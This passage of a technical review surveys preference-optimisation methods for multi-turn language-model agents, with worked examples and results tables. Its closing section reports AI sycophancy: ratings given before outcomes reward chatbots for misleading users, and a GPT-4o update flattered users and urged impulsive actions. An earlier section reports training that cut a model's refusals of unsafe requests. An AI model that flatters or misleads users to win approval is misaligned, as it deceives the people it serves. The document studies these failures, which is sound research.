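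Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating the luck term with a separate value model, which would bring DPO closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. They leave this for future work.

ETO's derivation uses a single normaliser that sums over whole trajectories, as though the agent chose the observations too. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that, in a random environment, this kind of calculation biases an agent towards betting on unlikely but favourable events. In the example, suppose the reference policy picks each action half the time and β is 1. Weighting whole trajectories by exp(R/β) would make the agent gamble 62% of the time, whereas the best policy under the KL penalty gambles only 20% of the time.

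Differences in trajectory length cause a separate problem. Suppose a successful trajectory has 10 turns, and a failed one has 40 because the agent kept repeating itself. Lowering the log-probability of every action in the failure by 0.1 lowers that trajectory's total by 4, while raising every action in the success by 0.1 raises its total by only 1. Training can therefore reduce the loss most easily by making the repetitive turns less likely, and the model learns less from the successful decisions.

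As in filtered SFT, one label covers every action in a trajectory, good or bad. *CLEANER* (2026) describes the same problem in online reinforcement learning. When an agent writes faulty code, corrects it and succeeds, the reward reinforces the faulty code along with the correction. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) notes that DPO on whole trajectories makes it hard to identify which steps caused a success. The next section covers comparisons between single steps or groups of steps, which address this problem more directly.

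### DMPO: weighting early actions more

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the penalty so that the normaliser no longer depends on the state. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in the occupancy measure, d^π(s,a), which is how often policy π reaches state s and takes action a, with later steps discounted by γ. The ideal solution is

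d*(s,a) = d_ref(s,a) · exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z,

where r(s,a) is the reward for a single step and Z is now one constant for all states and actions.

A trajectory with more steps still contributes more copies of log Z, so DMPO divides each trajectory's total by its discounted length. The copies then cancel. The resulting loss has the same form as multi-turn DPO, except that it multiplies the log-ratio for step t of a T-step trajectory by

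φ(t,T) = γ^t (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T), with t counted from 0.

The weights fall over a trajectory because an early action affects how often the agent reaches every later state. With γ = 0.9 and ten turns, the first action has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. The weights add up to 4.6 for a 10-turn trajectory and 9.4 for a 40-turn one, so the longer trajectory has about twice the total weight, compared with four times in plain DPO. A smaller γ brings the totals closer together but gives later decisions less weight.

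Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation is approximate. The state includes the whole history, so an agent can visit a good later state more often only if it also makes more visits to the states that lead there. The ideal occupancies may therefore be impossible to achieve. Xiong and colleagues show that the normaliser cancels under the original penalty in tasks with several turns if the environment has no randomness, although Shi and colleagues argue that it cannot cancel in such tasks.

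The experiments used the three ETO environments in two settings. In the "noisy" setting, the rejected trajectories included ones full of repeated actions or meaningless words, and in the "clean" setting the researchers removed these. The table shows some of the Llama-2-7B results, again on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Setting | Environment | DPO-based method | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | WebShop | 64.1 | 66.6 |
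| Noisy | ScienceWorld, unseen | 57.6 | 58.4 |
| Noisy | ALFWorld, seen | 47.4 | 43.3 |
| Clean | WebShop | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| Clean | ScienceWorld, seen | 68.5 | 72.4 |
| Clean | ScienceWorld, unseen | 61.1 | 61.7 |

The DPO-based method in the clean rows is ETO, and the lower ETO score mentioned above comes from these rows. DMPO usually did better, but often by less than a point. On WebShop, removing the noisy trajectories made a larger difference than changing the loss. DMPO's advantage was clearest when the rejected trajectories were long. In a test with Mistral-7B on ScienceWorld, DPO's score fell quickly as the rejected trajectories got longer, while DMPO's was more stable.

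Shi and colleagues attribute part of the improvement over SFT to errors accumulating less. Their experiments measure only final returns, so giving less weight to noisy late turns could explain the results equally well. The best value of γ was small with noisy data and larger with clean data, which fits the second explanation.

### When the preferred trajectory becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both the preferred and rejected replies become less probable. Suppose the preferred reply drops from 30% to 10% and the rejected one from 20% to 0.1%. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, but the model now gives 90% of its probability to other replies, up from 50%.

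Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it occurs even when training uses one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over other responses, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

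Their explanation is that similar replies have similar internal representations, so training the model to make one less likely also makes the other less likely. They measure similarity by summing the model's vectors over each reply and comparing the totals. Removing the pairs with the most similar replies from the data prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term to the objective. Two trajectories for the same agent task can also be very similar, since they may differ in only a few decisions, but these experiments did not include agents.

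PAPRIKA, a training method for agents that need to gather information, uses the SFT term. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*. They built ten groups of tasks, including twenty questions, customer service, Battleship and bandits. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted most tasks 20 times, with settings that encouraged variety. The researchers labelled the trajectory that succeeded in the fewest turns as preferred, and paired it with one picked at random from those that failed or took substantially longer.

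They first ran SFT on 17,181 successful trajectories and then trained on 5,260 pairs with the loss

L = L_DPO + α L_SFT, with α = 1.

The second term is the average SFT loss per token on the preferred trajectory, so it rises if that trajectory becomes less likely.

Training on all ten groups raised the average success rate by 47% of its original value. The agent also improved on tasks it wasn't trained on. When the researchers left the bandit tasks out of training, its success rate at finding the best button still rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. Gains on other groups were smaller, and performance on the code-guessing game Mastermind hardly improved. Scores on general tests changed little, from 84.4 to 85.4 on IFEval and from 46.7 to 46.2 on MMLU-Pro.

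These figures cover both stages together, so they don't show how much the pairs or the added SFT term contributed. In some groups, including twenty questions and customer service, the loss is not exact because another language model generates the observations, and its answers can vary. Choosing the fastest of 20 attempts also favours lucky attempts, because an agent that guesses the secret word early may have asked no better questions than one that needed more turns.

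### A gamble that wins most comparisons

In single-run comparisons between the safe action and the gamble, the gamble wins whenever it returns 6, which is 60% of the time. The label records only which action won, so a win by 1 point counts as much as a loss by 5. With an even reference policy and β = 0.1, the odds of gambling become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so DPO's ideal solution gambles 98% of the time. Its average return is 3.62, down from 4.30 for the reference policy.

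More data would not help, because the labels correctly record which run did better. A larger β limits the damage by keeping the policy closer to the reference. With β = 1, the agent gambles 60% of the time and earns 4.16.

Selecting the best of many attempts makes the bias stronger. If the even reference policy makes 20 attempts, the best one is a winning gamble 99.9% of the time. Comparisons between a gamble and a safe action would then almost always favour the gamble.

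Filtered SFT can lead to the same mistake. If developers keep only trajectories with a return of 6, the agent will always gamble and earn 3.60 on average. If they keep every return of at least 5, the agent will gamble 37.5% of the time and earn 4.48 on average, but the filter still removes the lost gambles from its training data.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates this for return conditioning. In its example, the agent has a safe action that always returns 1 and two gambles, and the data contain each action equally often. One gamble averages −2.5 but sometimes returns 1. That gamble accounts for a third of the trajectories with a return of 1, so an agent told to aim for 1 takes it a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has.

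### Using the size of the difference

An obvious correction is to require a bigger lead when the difference in returns is bigger. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives a general form for losses with a margin m:

L = −E[ log σ(r_w − r_l − m) ],

where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected items. A fixed m doesn't restore the lost information. In the gambling example, even a margin equal to the actual difference, 1 or 5 points, hardly helps, and the ideal policy still gambles 96% of the time. The loss is nearly linear for pairs the model gets badly wrong, so a larger margin adds little to the pull of the lost gambles.

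A squared loss works better. One version that Sun and colleagues describe trains the difference in implicit rewards to match the difference in returns:

[ β log(π(y_1|x)/π_ref(y_1|x)) − β log(π(y_2|x)/π_ref(y_2|x)) − (R_1 − R_2) ]².

The mean minimises average squared error. In 60% of pairs the gamble beats the safe action by 1, and in the other 40% it loses by 5, so the mean difference is −1.4. Fitting this difference makes the agent choose the safe action almost every time. Each pair still contains only one run of each action, but luck averages out across pairs because the loss takes into account the size of each difference.

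Whether using returns is enough depends on the form of the loss. Sun and colleagues also consider a version that first uses σ to convert the difference in returns into a probability. In the example, this version leads to gambling about 9% of the time, but if the returns are multiplied by 10 before the conversion, nearly all the probabilities become 0 or 1 and the rate goes back up to 98%.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the squared loss to conversations. Its method, REFUEL, picks a point in a conversation, samples two replies from the current model and continues the conversation from each one to its end. The difference between the final rewards is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference in Q between the two replies, so the method allows for a user who responds unpredictably.

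In conversations with a simulated user, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with REFUEL did better than versions trained with DPO, particularly in later turns. It outperformed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in long conversations. REFUEL also collects new conversations as the model changes, so the results don't isolate the benefit of using the size of the difference.

Developers can also average several runs of each action before labelling a pair. With two runs each, the gamble has the higher average only if it wins both times, which happens 36% of the time. DPO then chooses the safe action. The table compares the ideal solutions, with an even reference policy and β = 0.1 where it applies:

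| Training signal | Share of gambles | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50% | 4.30 |
| Filtered SFT, returns of 6 only | 100% | 3.60 |
| DPO, single runs | 98% | 3.62 |
| DPO, margin equal to the difference in returns | 96% | 3.65 |
| DPO, averages of two runs | 0.3% | 5.00 |
| Squared loss on the difference in returns | Under 0.001% | 5.00 |

Two runs are enough here because the gamble is clearly worse on average. A gamble that wins 80% of the time would average 4.8, still less than the safe action, but it would win both runs 64% of the time. Developers would need to run each action four times before the gamble lost most comparisons.

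Averaging is also difficult when no two recorded trajectories take the same actions. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, groups similar trajectories and gives each the average return of its group. It trains the grouping so that knowing a trajectory's group does not help predict what the environment will do next, which stops it from separating lucky and unlucky runs of the same behaviour. In the game Connect Four, against an opponent that played partly at random, the resulting agent scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for an agent conditioned on the original returns.

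## Assigning credit to single steps and groups of steps

A failed 30-step code repair may contain 29 sound decisions and one edit that caused the failure. DPO on whole trajectories lowers the probability of all 30 steps relative to those in the preferred trajectory. For steps common in both preferred and rejected trajectories, such as reading a file before editing it, the increases and decreases in probability largely cancel over many pairs.

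The remaining problem is noise. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) studies this in online training and attributes part of the noise to routine turns, which add variance to the update but no expected signal. Suppose only one turn in 30 affects the outcome and every turn adds the same amount of independent noise. The update then has 30 times the variance of one computed only from the turn that matters, so training needs about 30 times as many trajectories to average the noise down to the same level.

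Developers can narrow the comparison by making two trajectories share a history. If both begin with the same 12 steps, the log-ratios for those steps cancel in the DPO loss, so the loss depends only on the steps after the trajectories diverge. Deciding which of the two next actions is better is harder, because most environments give no score until the task ends.

### Branching from an expert's trajectory

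Iterative step-level Process Refinement (IPR) estimates the missing score by playing the task out. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, begin with an agent trained by SFT on expert trajectories and then proceed as follows:

1. Give the agent the first t − 1 steps of an expert trajectory. Let it choose its own action at step t and continue to the end.
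2. Estimate the value of the expert's action and of the agent's. A frozen copy of the SFT agent, called the scorer, continues the task five times from each, and the average final return is the estimate.
3. Keep the pair if the expert's action scores higher by more than a set margin and the agent's own run also ended with a lower return than the expert's.
4. Train on the pairs and return to step 1 with the new agent.

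Each pair contains everything after the split, not just the two actions at step t. If the agent goes wrong at step 13, training also makes the later steps of the losing branch less likely. The full loss is the sum of a DPO loss on these pairs, a DPO loss on whole trajectories and an SFT loss on the expert's trajectory.

The team tested IPR with Llama-2-7B on WebShop, ALFWorld and InterCodeSQL, where the agent queries a database and its return depends on how far its records overlap with the correct ones. The table gives average returns on a scale from 0 to 100:

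| Method | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 | 54.9 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 74.7 |
| IPR without step pairs | 66.4 | 58.0 | 70.2 |
| IPR without trajectory pairs | 70.2 | 59.3 | 72.4 |
| IPR without the SFT term | 61.8 | 31.7 | 64.9 |

Without the step pairs, IPR is about as good as ETO, so the step pairs probably account for most of its advantage. But the SFT term matters more than either kind of pair. Removing it nearly halves the score on InterCodeSQL, as one would expect if DPO alone made the preferred actions less likely.

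The IPR and ETO scores are somewhat optimistic because each is from the method's best-scoring round. On WebShop, IPR scored 63.6 after one round, 63.7 after two, 71.3 after four and 68.1 after five.

### How many continuations a label needs

Suppose the agent eventually succeeds 60% of the time after one action and 50% of the time after another. With n continuations from each, the standard error of the estimated difference is

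√(0.6 × 0.4/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n) = 0.7/√n.

For n = 5 this is 31 percentage points, three times the difference itself.

| Continuations from each action | Standard error | Better action scores higher | Worse action scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 points | 50% | 26% |
| 20 | 16 points | 68% | 21% |
| 50 | 10 points | 82% | 13% |
| 200 | 5 points | 98% | 2% |

Comparing two actions at every step of a 30-step trajectory takes 300 continuations with 5 per action, or 12,000 with 200 per action. If the average continuation lasts 15 steps, a single trajectory requires 4,500 model calls in the first case and 180,000 in the second.

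Noisy labels can still be useful when there are many of them. At n = 5, the better action wins about two thirds of the untied comparisons, so DPO would learn to prefer it given enough pairs. This depends on the model treating similar histories as the same state, as does joining the good halves of two trajectories.

IPR's margin removes many of the doubtful pairs. In ALFWorld the margin is 0.5, so the expert's action needs at least three more successes out of five than the agent's. If the agent's action cuts the chance of success from 90% to 30%, the pair passes 68% of the time. If it cuts the chance from 60% to 50%, the pair passes 10% of the time. The method therefore finds large mistakes and misses most small ones. IPR also never prefers the agent's action to the expert's, so its errors all favour the expert. When the agent's action is 10 percentage points better, the pair still passes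 about 3% of the time, and IPR discards any pair in which the agent's action scores higher, even when that action is better.

Xiong and colleagues checked IPR's labels on WebShop against a rule that scores each page by how close its products come to the request. The labels agreed with the rule up to 82% of the time. But this check used a margin of 0.35, while training on WebShop used 0.01, so the training labels were probably less accurate.

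Other ways of estimating a step's value take less computation. The same team trained a reward model on 70,000 actions with estimated values and used its predictions in place of continuations. With this method, Llama-2-7B scored 68.9 on WebShop, compared with 67.4 for ETO and 71.3 for the full method. The reward model also helped Llama-3-8B, whose actions were not in its training data.

Another option is to let a smaller model write the continuations. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, did this for models that solve mathematics, science and logic problems in written steps. They used eight continuations per partial solution and a learned critic that judges unfinished ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations on some benchmarks, and the model in training wrote its own on the harder ones. They kept a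 pair only if one step's estimated chance of success was about 1.5 times the other's. If the true chances were 60% and 50%, the ratio would be 1.2, so they would keep the pair only if sampling error inflated the estimated ratio. They did not test the method on agents that act in an environment.

### Values that assume a weaker agent

The estimate also depends on which agent generates the continuations, and sampling more of them does not fix this. IPR uses the SFT agent as its scorer, so it estimates a step's value for that agent, not for the better agent that training is meant to produce.

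Suppose a repair agent can either edit the code at once or first write a script that reproduces the fault. The SFT agent succeeds 40% of the time when it edits at once, but only 30% when it writes the script first, because it often misreads the script's output. A stronger agent would succeed 50% of the time by editing at once and 70% by writing the script first. Labels based on the SFT agent's continuations would favour editing at once, however many continuations were sampled, and the agent would get less practice at the approach that eventually works better.

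The labels are still somewhat useful, because a standard result in reinforcement learning is that an agent that always picks the action with the highest value for the old policy does at least as well as the old policy. Repeating the process with the improved agent as scorer could improve the agent further. IPR collects new actions from the updated agent in each round but keeps the scorer's parameters fixed, so the gap between the agent and the scorer widens as training succeeds.

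### Comparing groups of steps

Some actions are worth little alone. Fetching an apple from a fridge in ALFWorld means walking to the fridge, opening it and taking the apple. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, therefore compare short groups of actions. Their method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They tried four ways of splitting an expert trajectory:

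- three groups of equal length;
- groups of three actions each;
- a new group wherever the SFT agent is unusually unsure what to do next, with the threshold set at the top 20% of its uncertainty scores;
- subtasks that GPT-4o picks out from the transcript.

For each expert group, the SFT agent produces a losing group by taking the same number of actions from the same history. The SFT agent then continues five times from the end of each group, and the average return is the group's estimated value. The paper's illustration uses three continuations from a group that consists of going to the sink and cleaning an apple. Two of the three put the apple in the fridge, so the group's estimated value is 0.67. As in IPR, this value estimates the expected return when the SFT agent continues from that point.

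Grouping actions can make the difference in success rates larger, although an estimate from five continuations is no more precise. If three poor actions together cut the chance of success from 60% to 30%, about 20 continuations of each group bring the standard error down to half the difference. For a single action that lowers the chance of success by 10 points, reaching the same ratio takes about 200 continuations of each option. However, all the actions in a group share one label, so training still penalises a sound action inside a losing group.

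The paper also states a theorem that group comparisons have far lower variance than step or trajectory comparisons, in exchange for a small bias. The theorem offers little support for these experiments. With a maximum return of 1, an allowed bias of 0.1 and the paper's β of 0.3, it requires groups of 39 steps for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and 637 steps for γ = 0.99, but ALFWorld tasks stop after 30. The claimed advantage over step comparisons also doesn't follow from the proof's formulas. For N trajectories of T steps, they give a variance of order 1/(NT) for single steps and k/(NT) for groups of k steps.

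HPL trains on the group pairs in a fixed order, or curriculum. It sorts them into a three-by-three grid by group length and by the gap between the two estimated values, with larger gaps counted as easier. Training starts with short, easy pairs, then adds short pairs of medium difficulty and easy pairs of medium length, and finally uses all nine cells. With five continuations and returns of 0 or 1, the gap is a multiple of 0.2, and chance can easily move it by 0.2 or 0.4, so the difficulty ratings are rough.

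The final loss has four parts:

L = L_SFT + L_trajectory + L_step + L_group.

The last three are DPO losses, and L_step uses pairs built the same way as IPR's. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, averaged over three training runs. The ALFWorld columns give success rates, and the next two columns give average returns. The overall average also includes success rates on WebShop and InterCodeSQL.

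| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.6 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 66.7 | 60.9 |
| ETO | 72.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 63.5 |
| IPR | 73.1 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 68.9 | 63.8 |
| HPL, three equal groups | 78.3 | 78.9 | 62.1 | 69.6 | 65.2 |
| HPL, groups of three actions | 85.7 | 78.6 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 66.3 |
| HPL, split by uncertainty | 83.1 | 83.3 | 62.8 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
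| HPL, split by GPT-4o | 82.6 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 70.4 | 67.3 |

Nearly all of HPL's gain over IPR is in ALFWorld, where tasks are longest and divide naturally into subtasks. On WebShop, the best version of HPL is only one point ahead of IPR. Using GPT-4o to group the actions gave the best average, but starting a new group after every third action did better on the seen ALFWorld tasks. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the overall averages were 52.0 for SFT, 55.5 for IPR and 59.4 for HPL with GPT-4o's groups.

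IPR led ETO by only 0.3 points at the larger size and 0.1 at the smaller, compared with an average of three points in the original IPR experiments. The number of rounds may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues describe a protocol with a single round of data collection, whereas IPR needed three or four rounds to overtake ETO in the original WebShop results.

A separate ablation suggests that training order matters a good deal. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 67.8 with the full curriculum, 66.9 when only difficulty determined the order, 66.7 when only length did, and 65.3 with all the pairs mixed together. IPR averaged 63.8, so more than half of HPL's lead seems to come from the curriculum. The team also removed each DPO loss in turn, and performance fell most without the group loss. That test can't show whether the group loss itself or the curriculum was responsible, because the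 curriculum applies only to the group pairs and was removed with them.

### Working back from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment avoids the extra continuations by asking how much more common an action is among successful runs than among all runs. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trace the idea to a 2019 paper by Harutyunyan and colleagues. Let h(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s among the runs that go on to succeed. When returns are 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives

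h(a|s)/π(a|s) = Q(s,a)/V(s).

In the cancellation example, staff ask a question in 30% of all conversations and in 41% of the successful ones. The ratio of the second figure to the first is 1.36, which equals the question's success rate (80%) divided by the overall success rate (59%). For the discount, the ratio is 0.85. The ratio is above 1 for an action that makes success more likely and exactly 1 for an irrelevant action.

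Counting works for two standard replies but not for free text, where almost every action is unique. *GraphHCA* (2026) identifies estimating h as the method's main practical difficulty. Tan and colleagues' HCAPO estimates h by adding the successful outcome to the prompt and having the agent's own model recalculate each action's probability. Combined with GRPO, HCAPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop.

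HCAPO only roughly approximates the true ratio because it divides an action's recalculated probability by the average for the whole trajectory instead of by that action's original probability. An action that was nearly certain all along should have a ratio of 1, but it can score well above 1 if the other actions were harder to predict.

Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO), from July 2026, deals with unique actions by grouping them by meaning. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, use a small embedding model to convert each state and action into a list of numbers, so that two differently worded searches for the same fact end up close together. They then compare two clouds of points, one from the current agent's steps and the other from the steps of successful trajectories. The score v is the solution to

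max_v { E_success[v] − E_current[v] },

with the restriction that the scores of two steps can differ by no more than the distance between them. This maximum is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the points would have to move to turn one cloud into the other. Steps that resemble those in successful runs get high scores. The restriction keeps the scores from varying wildly but also introduces bias, since a good action unlike anything in the successful runs will score badly.

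HPO adds the normalised score to the usual GRPO advantage, giving the score half the weight of the advantage. In one failed run, the agent had to name the museum that holds a certain bone casket. It ran a useful search and then picked the wrong museum from the results. HPO's step score was +1.20 for the search and −0.57 for the answer, whereas GRPO alone would have given both the same negative weight.

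In a successful run, the agent made two searches, gave the right answer in an invalid format and then corrected the format. GRPO gave every step +1.29. HPO gave the invalid answer a step score of −0.47. If the outcome part stays at 1.29, the combined weight for that answer is still about +0.70, compared with +1.00 for the first search. Training would still reinforce the mistake, but less strongly.

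On seven question-answering benchmarks with a search tool, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.5% with GRPO, 40.5% with PPO and about 44% with HPO. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, the success rates were 87% with GRPO, 89% with PPO and 93% with HPO. The search tasks are weak evidence about long horizons because they allowed at most four turns, but TextCraft allowed 30. For every method, the team reported results from the saved version of the model that did best in testing.

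### Credit through a strategy

*StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the choice of a strategy from its execution. Before its first action, the agent writes a short strategy, which stays in the prompt for the whole task. For each training task, the agent tries four strategies, eight times each. Comparing the strategies shows which ones work better, and comparing attempts that share a strategy shows which ones carried it out better.

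A strategy's score is the average return of the best half of its attempts, so that a few poorly executed attempts don't lower the score of a good strategy. With returns of 0 or 1, a strategy that succeeds in four of eight attempts gets the same perfect score as one that succeeds in all eight. A strategy with a 50% chance of success on each attempt scores 0.86 on average. The rule therefore does little to favour a reliable strategy over one that often fails.

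Within an attempt, all actions still share the final return. To assign credit more finely, the agent rereads the finished trajectory and marks the steps that neither followed the strategy nor made progress. Each marked step receives a penalty of 0.1.

With a 7-billion-parameter model and 32 attempts per task for both methods, StraTA beat GRPO by 93.1% to 79.3% on ALFWorld and by 84.2% to 71.5% on WebShop. On ScienceWorld it scored 63.5 to GRPO's 41.8. Better credit for single steps explains only part of this, as an ablation with a 3-billion-parameter model shows:

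| Version of StraTA | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies only | 79.0% | 64.0% |
| With more varied strategies | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| With penalties for marked steps | 81.9% | 66.7% |
| With both | 88.6% | 73.4% |

In ALFWorld, most of the improvement came from trying more varied plans, which helps exploration. The penalties mattered more on WebShop, especially when combined with varied plans. The ablation has no GRPO run under the same conditions, so it doesn't show what the strategies contribute alone. Xue and colleagues note that a fixed strategy can hurt performance if the situation changes during the task.

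### Data and model calls

The methods obtain their finer credit in quite different ways:

| Method | Extra data | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| IPR | Expert trajectories | Five continuations from each action compared |
| HPL | Expert trajectories, split into groups | Five continuations from each group, as well as IPR's |
| HCAPO | None | Another scoring pass over the agent's actions |
| HPO, with stored successes | Eight successful trajectories per task | An embedding of every step |
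| StraTA | None | 32 candidate strategies and 32 reviews for every 32 attempts |

Gao and colleagues counted the model calls for ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. ETO needed about 30,000, IPR's step comparisons 750,000, and HPL's group comparisons around 200,000. But HPL's full loss uses all three kinds of pair, which brings its total to about a million calls. The GPT-4o version also uses GPT-4o to split every expert trajectory.

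HPO's calculations add about two seconds to each training step, or less than 0.8%. That figure excludes the work of collecting the stored successes. If the initial model solves a task 10% of the time, collecting eight successes takes about 80 attempts. For a 30-step task, StraTA's strategies and reviews add 64 calls to the 960 the agent makes to act, although each review requires processing a whole trajectory.

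IPR and HPL also have to return the environment to an earlier state before branching from it. They can do this in a simulated house by replaying the recorded actions, but not in a conversation with a real customer. HCAPO, HPO and StraTA need only complete attempts, but the current model has to keep producing new ones throughout training.

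## What the preference label measures

ETO, IPR and HPL all use measured or estimated returns to decide which item in a pair is better. The DPO loss doesn't require this, because it favours whichever item is labelled better, whatever the reason for the label. Preference training therefore targets outcomes only if the labels are based on them.

Labels can be based on an expert's choice, people's approval of a reply as they read it, or the reply's later consequences. In the cancellation example, these labels could easily differ. The staff usually offered the discount, and a customer may well prefer an immediate discount to a question. Only the company's accounts show that asking the question is worth more.

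### Preferring the expert's action

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, build preference pairs from expert trajectories without ever running the environment:

1. Train a model by SFT on the expert trajectories and freeze a copy as the reference policy.
2. At a state from an expert trajectory, have the current model propose four actions, but execute none of them.
3. Discard proposals that a program can't read and those that make the same decision as the expert. If nothing remains, skip the state.
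4. Label the expert's action as better and the model's most probable remaining proposal as worse.
5. Train on these pairs with a DPO loss plus an SFT term, then return to step 2 with the new model.

The training data also includes the same decision in several formats, for example with renamed tools, so that the model learns the decision rather than its wording.

One of the tests was τ-bench retail, in which an agent serves a simulated shop customer over many turns. The table shows success rates for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, with the mean and standard deviation over three training runs:

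| Training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5% ± 1.8 |
| SFT | 21.7% ± 2.2 |
| SFT with varied formats | 23.8% ± 4.2 |
| DFT | 33.0% ± 3.0 |
| ETO | 20.9% ± 11.8 |
| GRPO | 40.0% ± 2.5 |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4% ± 3.5 |

Agentic-DPO nearly doubled the SFT score and came within 1.4 points of GRPO, a difference too small to rank the two. Compared with an SFT step, a training step took 1.6 times as long with Agentic-DPO and 13.6 times as long with GRPO. The expert trajectories and the test tasks come from the benchmark's public release, so any overlap between them would favour methods that copy the expert.

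ETO, whose labels do come from returns, scored slightly below SFT on average and varied widely between runs. With the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models, ETO was much more stable and beat SFT by 10 to 12 points, but Agentic-DPO still did better at both sizes. Chen and Yuille attribute the instability to comparing full trajectories. Outcome labels may therefore not produce a better agent if they are too coarse to learn from reliably.

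The method depends heavily on SFT. On StableToolBench, a separate test of tool use, removing the initial SFT stage reduced the success rate to 0% for both a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, because the program could not read any of their actions. With that stage kept but the SFT term dropped from the later loss, the Qwen model scored 72.5%, compared with 90.9% for the full method. It had scored 83.4% after SFT with varied formats, so the preference loss alone made it worse.

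### A sharper form of imitation

The mathematics shows why the two losses work well together. Let q be the expert's action probabilities in some state, and suppose the rejected actions are random samples from the reference policy. At the start of preference training, the gradients with respect to the model's raw scores are

∇L_SFT = π_ref − q and ∇L_DPO = (β/2)(π_ref − q).

The first preference update therefore points in the same direction as an SFT update. In the actual method, the rejected action always differs from the expert's, which changes the direction somewhat. Chen and Yuille prove that a small enough step still brings the model closer to an expert who always makes the same choice in that state.

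The experiments used β = 0.008 and gave the SFT term a weight of 0.5. Suppose the model gives the expert's action a probability of 90% and a single wrong action the other 10%. Ignoring an adjustment for the length of the action, the SFT term then pushes about 12 times as hard as the preference term. At 99%, the two are nearly equal. The SFT term weakens as the model approaches the expert, while the preference term keeps widening the gap between the expert's action and the alternative the model is most likely to choose.

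This sharpening is useful when the expert's action is right. DFT also sharpens imitation, by giving less weight to tokens the model finds improbable, and it gained 11.3 points over SFT, compared with 19.7 for Agentic-DPO. Neither method uses returns, so an agent can get much better results without outcome labels, but it needs an expert whose choices already lead to good outcomes.

The cancellation agent has no such expert. If it starts by copying the staff's 70/30 split, the discount will be labelled better in about 64% of first-round pairs, and the preference term will make the agent even less likely to ask the question.

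The labels can also be wrong when the agent's action differs from the expert's but works equally well. For example, if a repair agent proposes to run the tests first and the expert opened a file first, training marks the agent's proposal as worse. The method also does little to reduce covariate shift, because the pairs come only from states in the expert trajectories. Chen and Yuille partly address this by inserting an invented mistake into some histories and training the model to continue with the expert's next action.

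### Approval before the consequences

People usually compare two pieces of advice before anyone has acted on either. They have to predict what will follow, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. A shopping chatbot that wrongly claims a television has 8K resolution may please the customer until the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on ratings given before the outcome is known rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic.

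OpenAI had a problem of this kind with an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. It released the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the main reward. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The update changed several things at once, so the incident doesn't show how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

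Even a slight bias in the ratings can greatly change how the trained model behaves. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence that people are more likely to prefer replies that match the user's views. Suppose the reference policy agrees with the user half the time, and the agreeing reply wins 55% of comparisons despite being no better. With β = 0.1, the ideal DPO policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4, so the trained model agrees 88% of the time.

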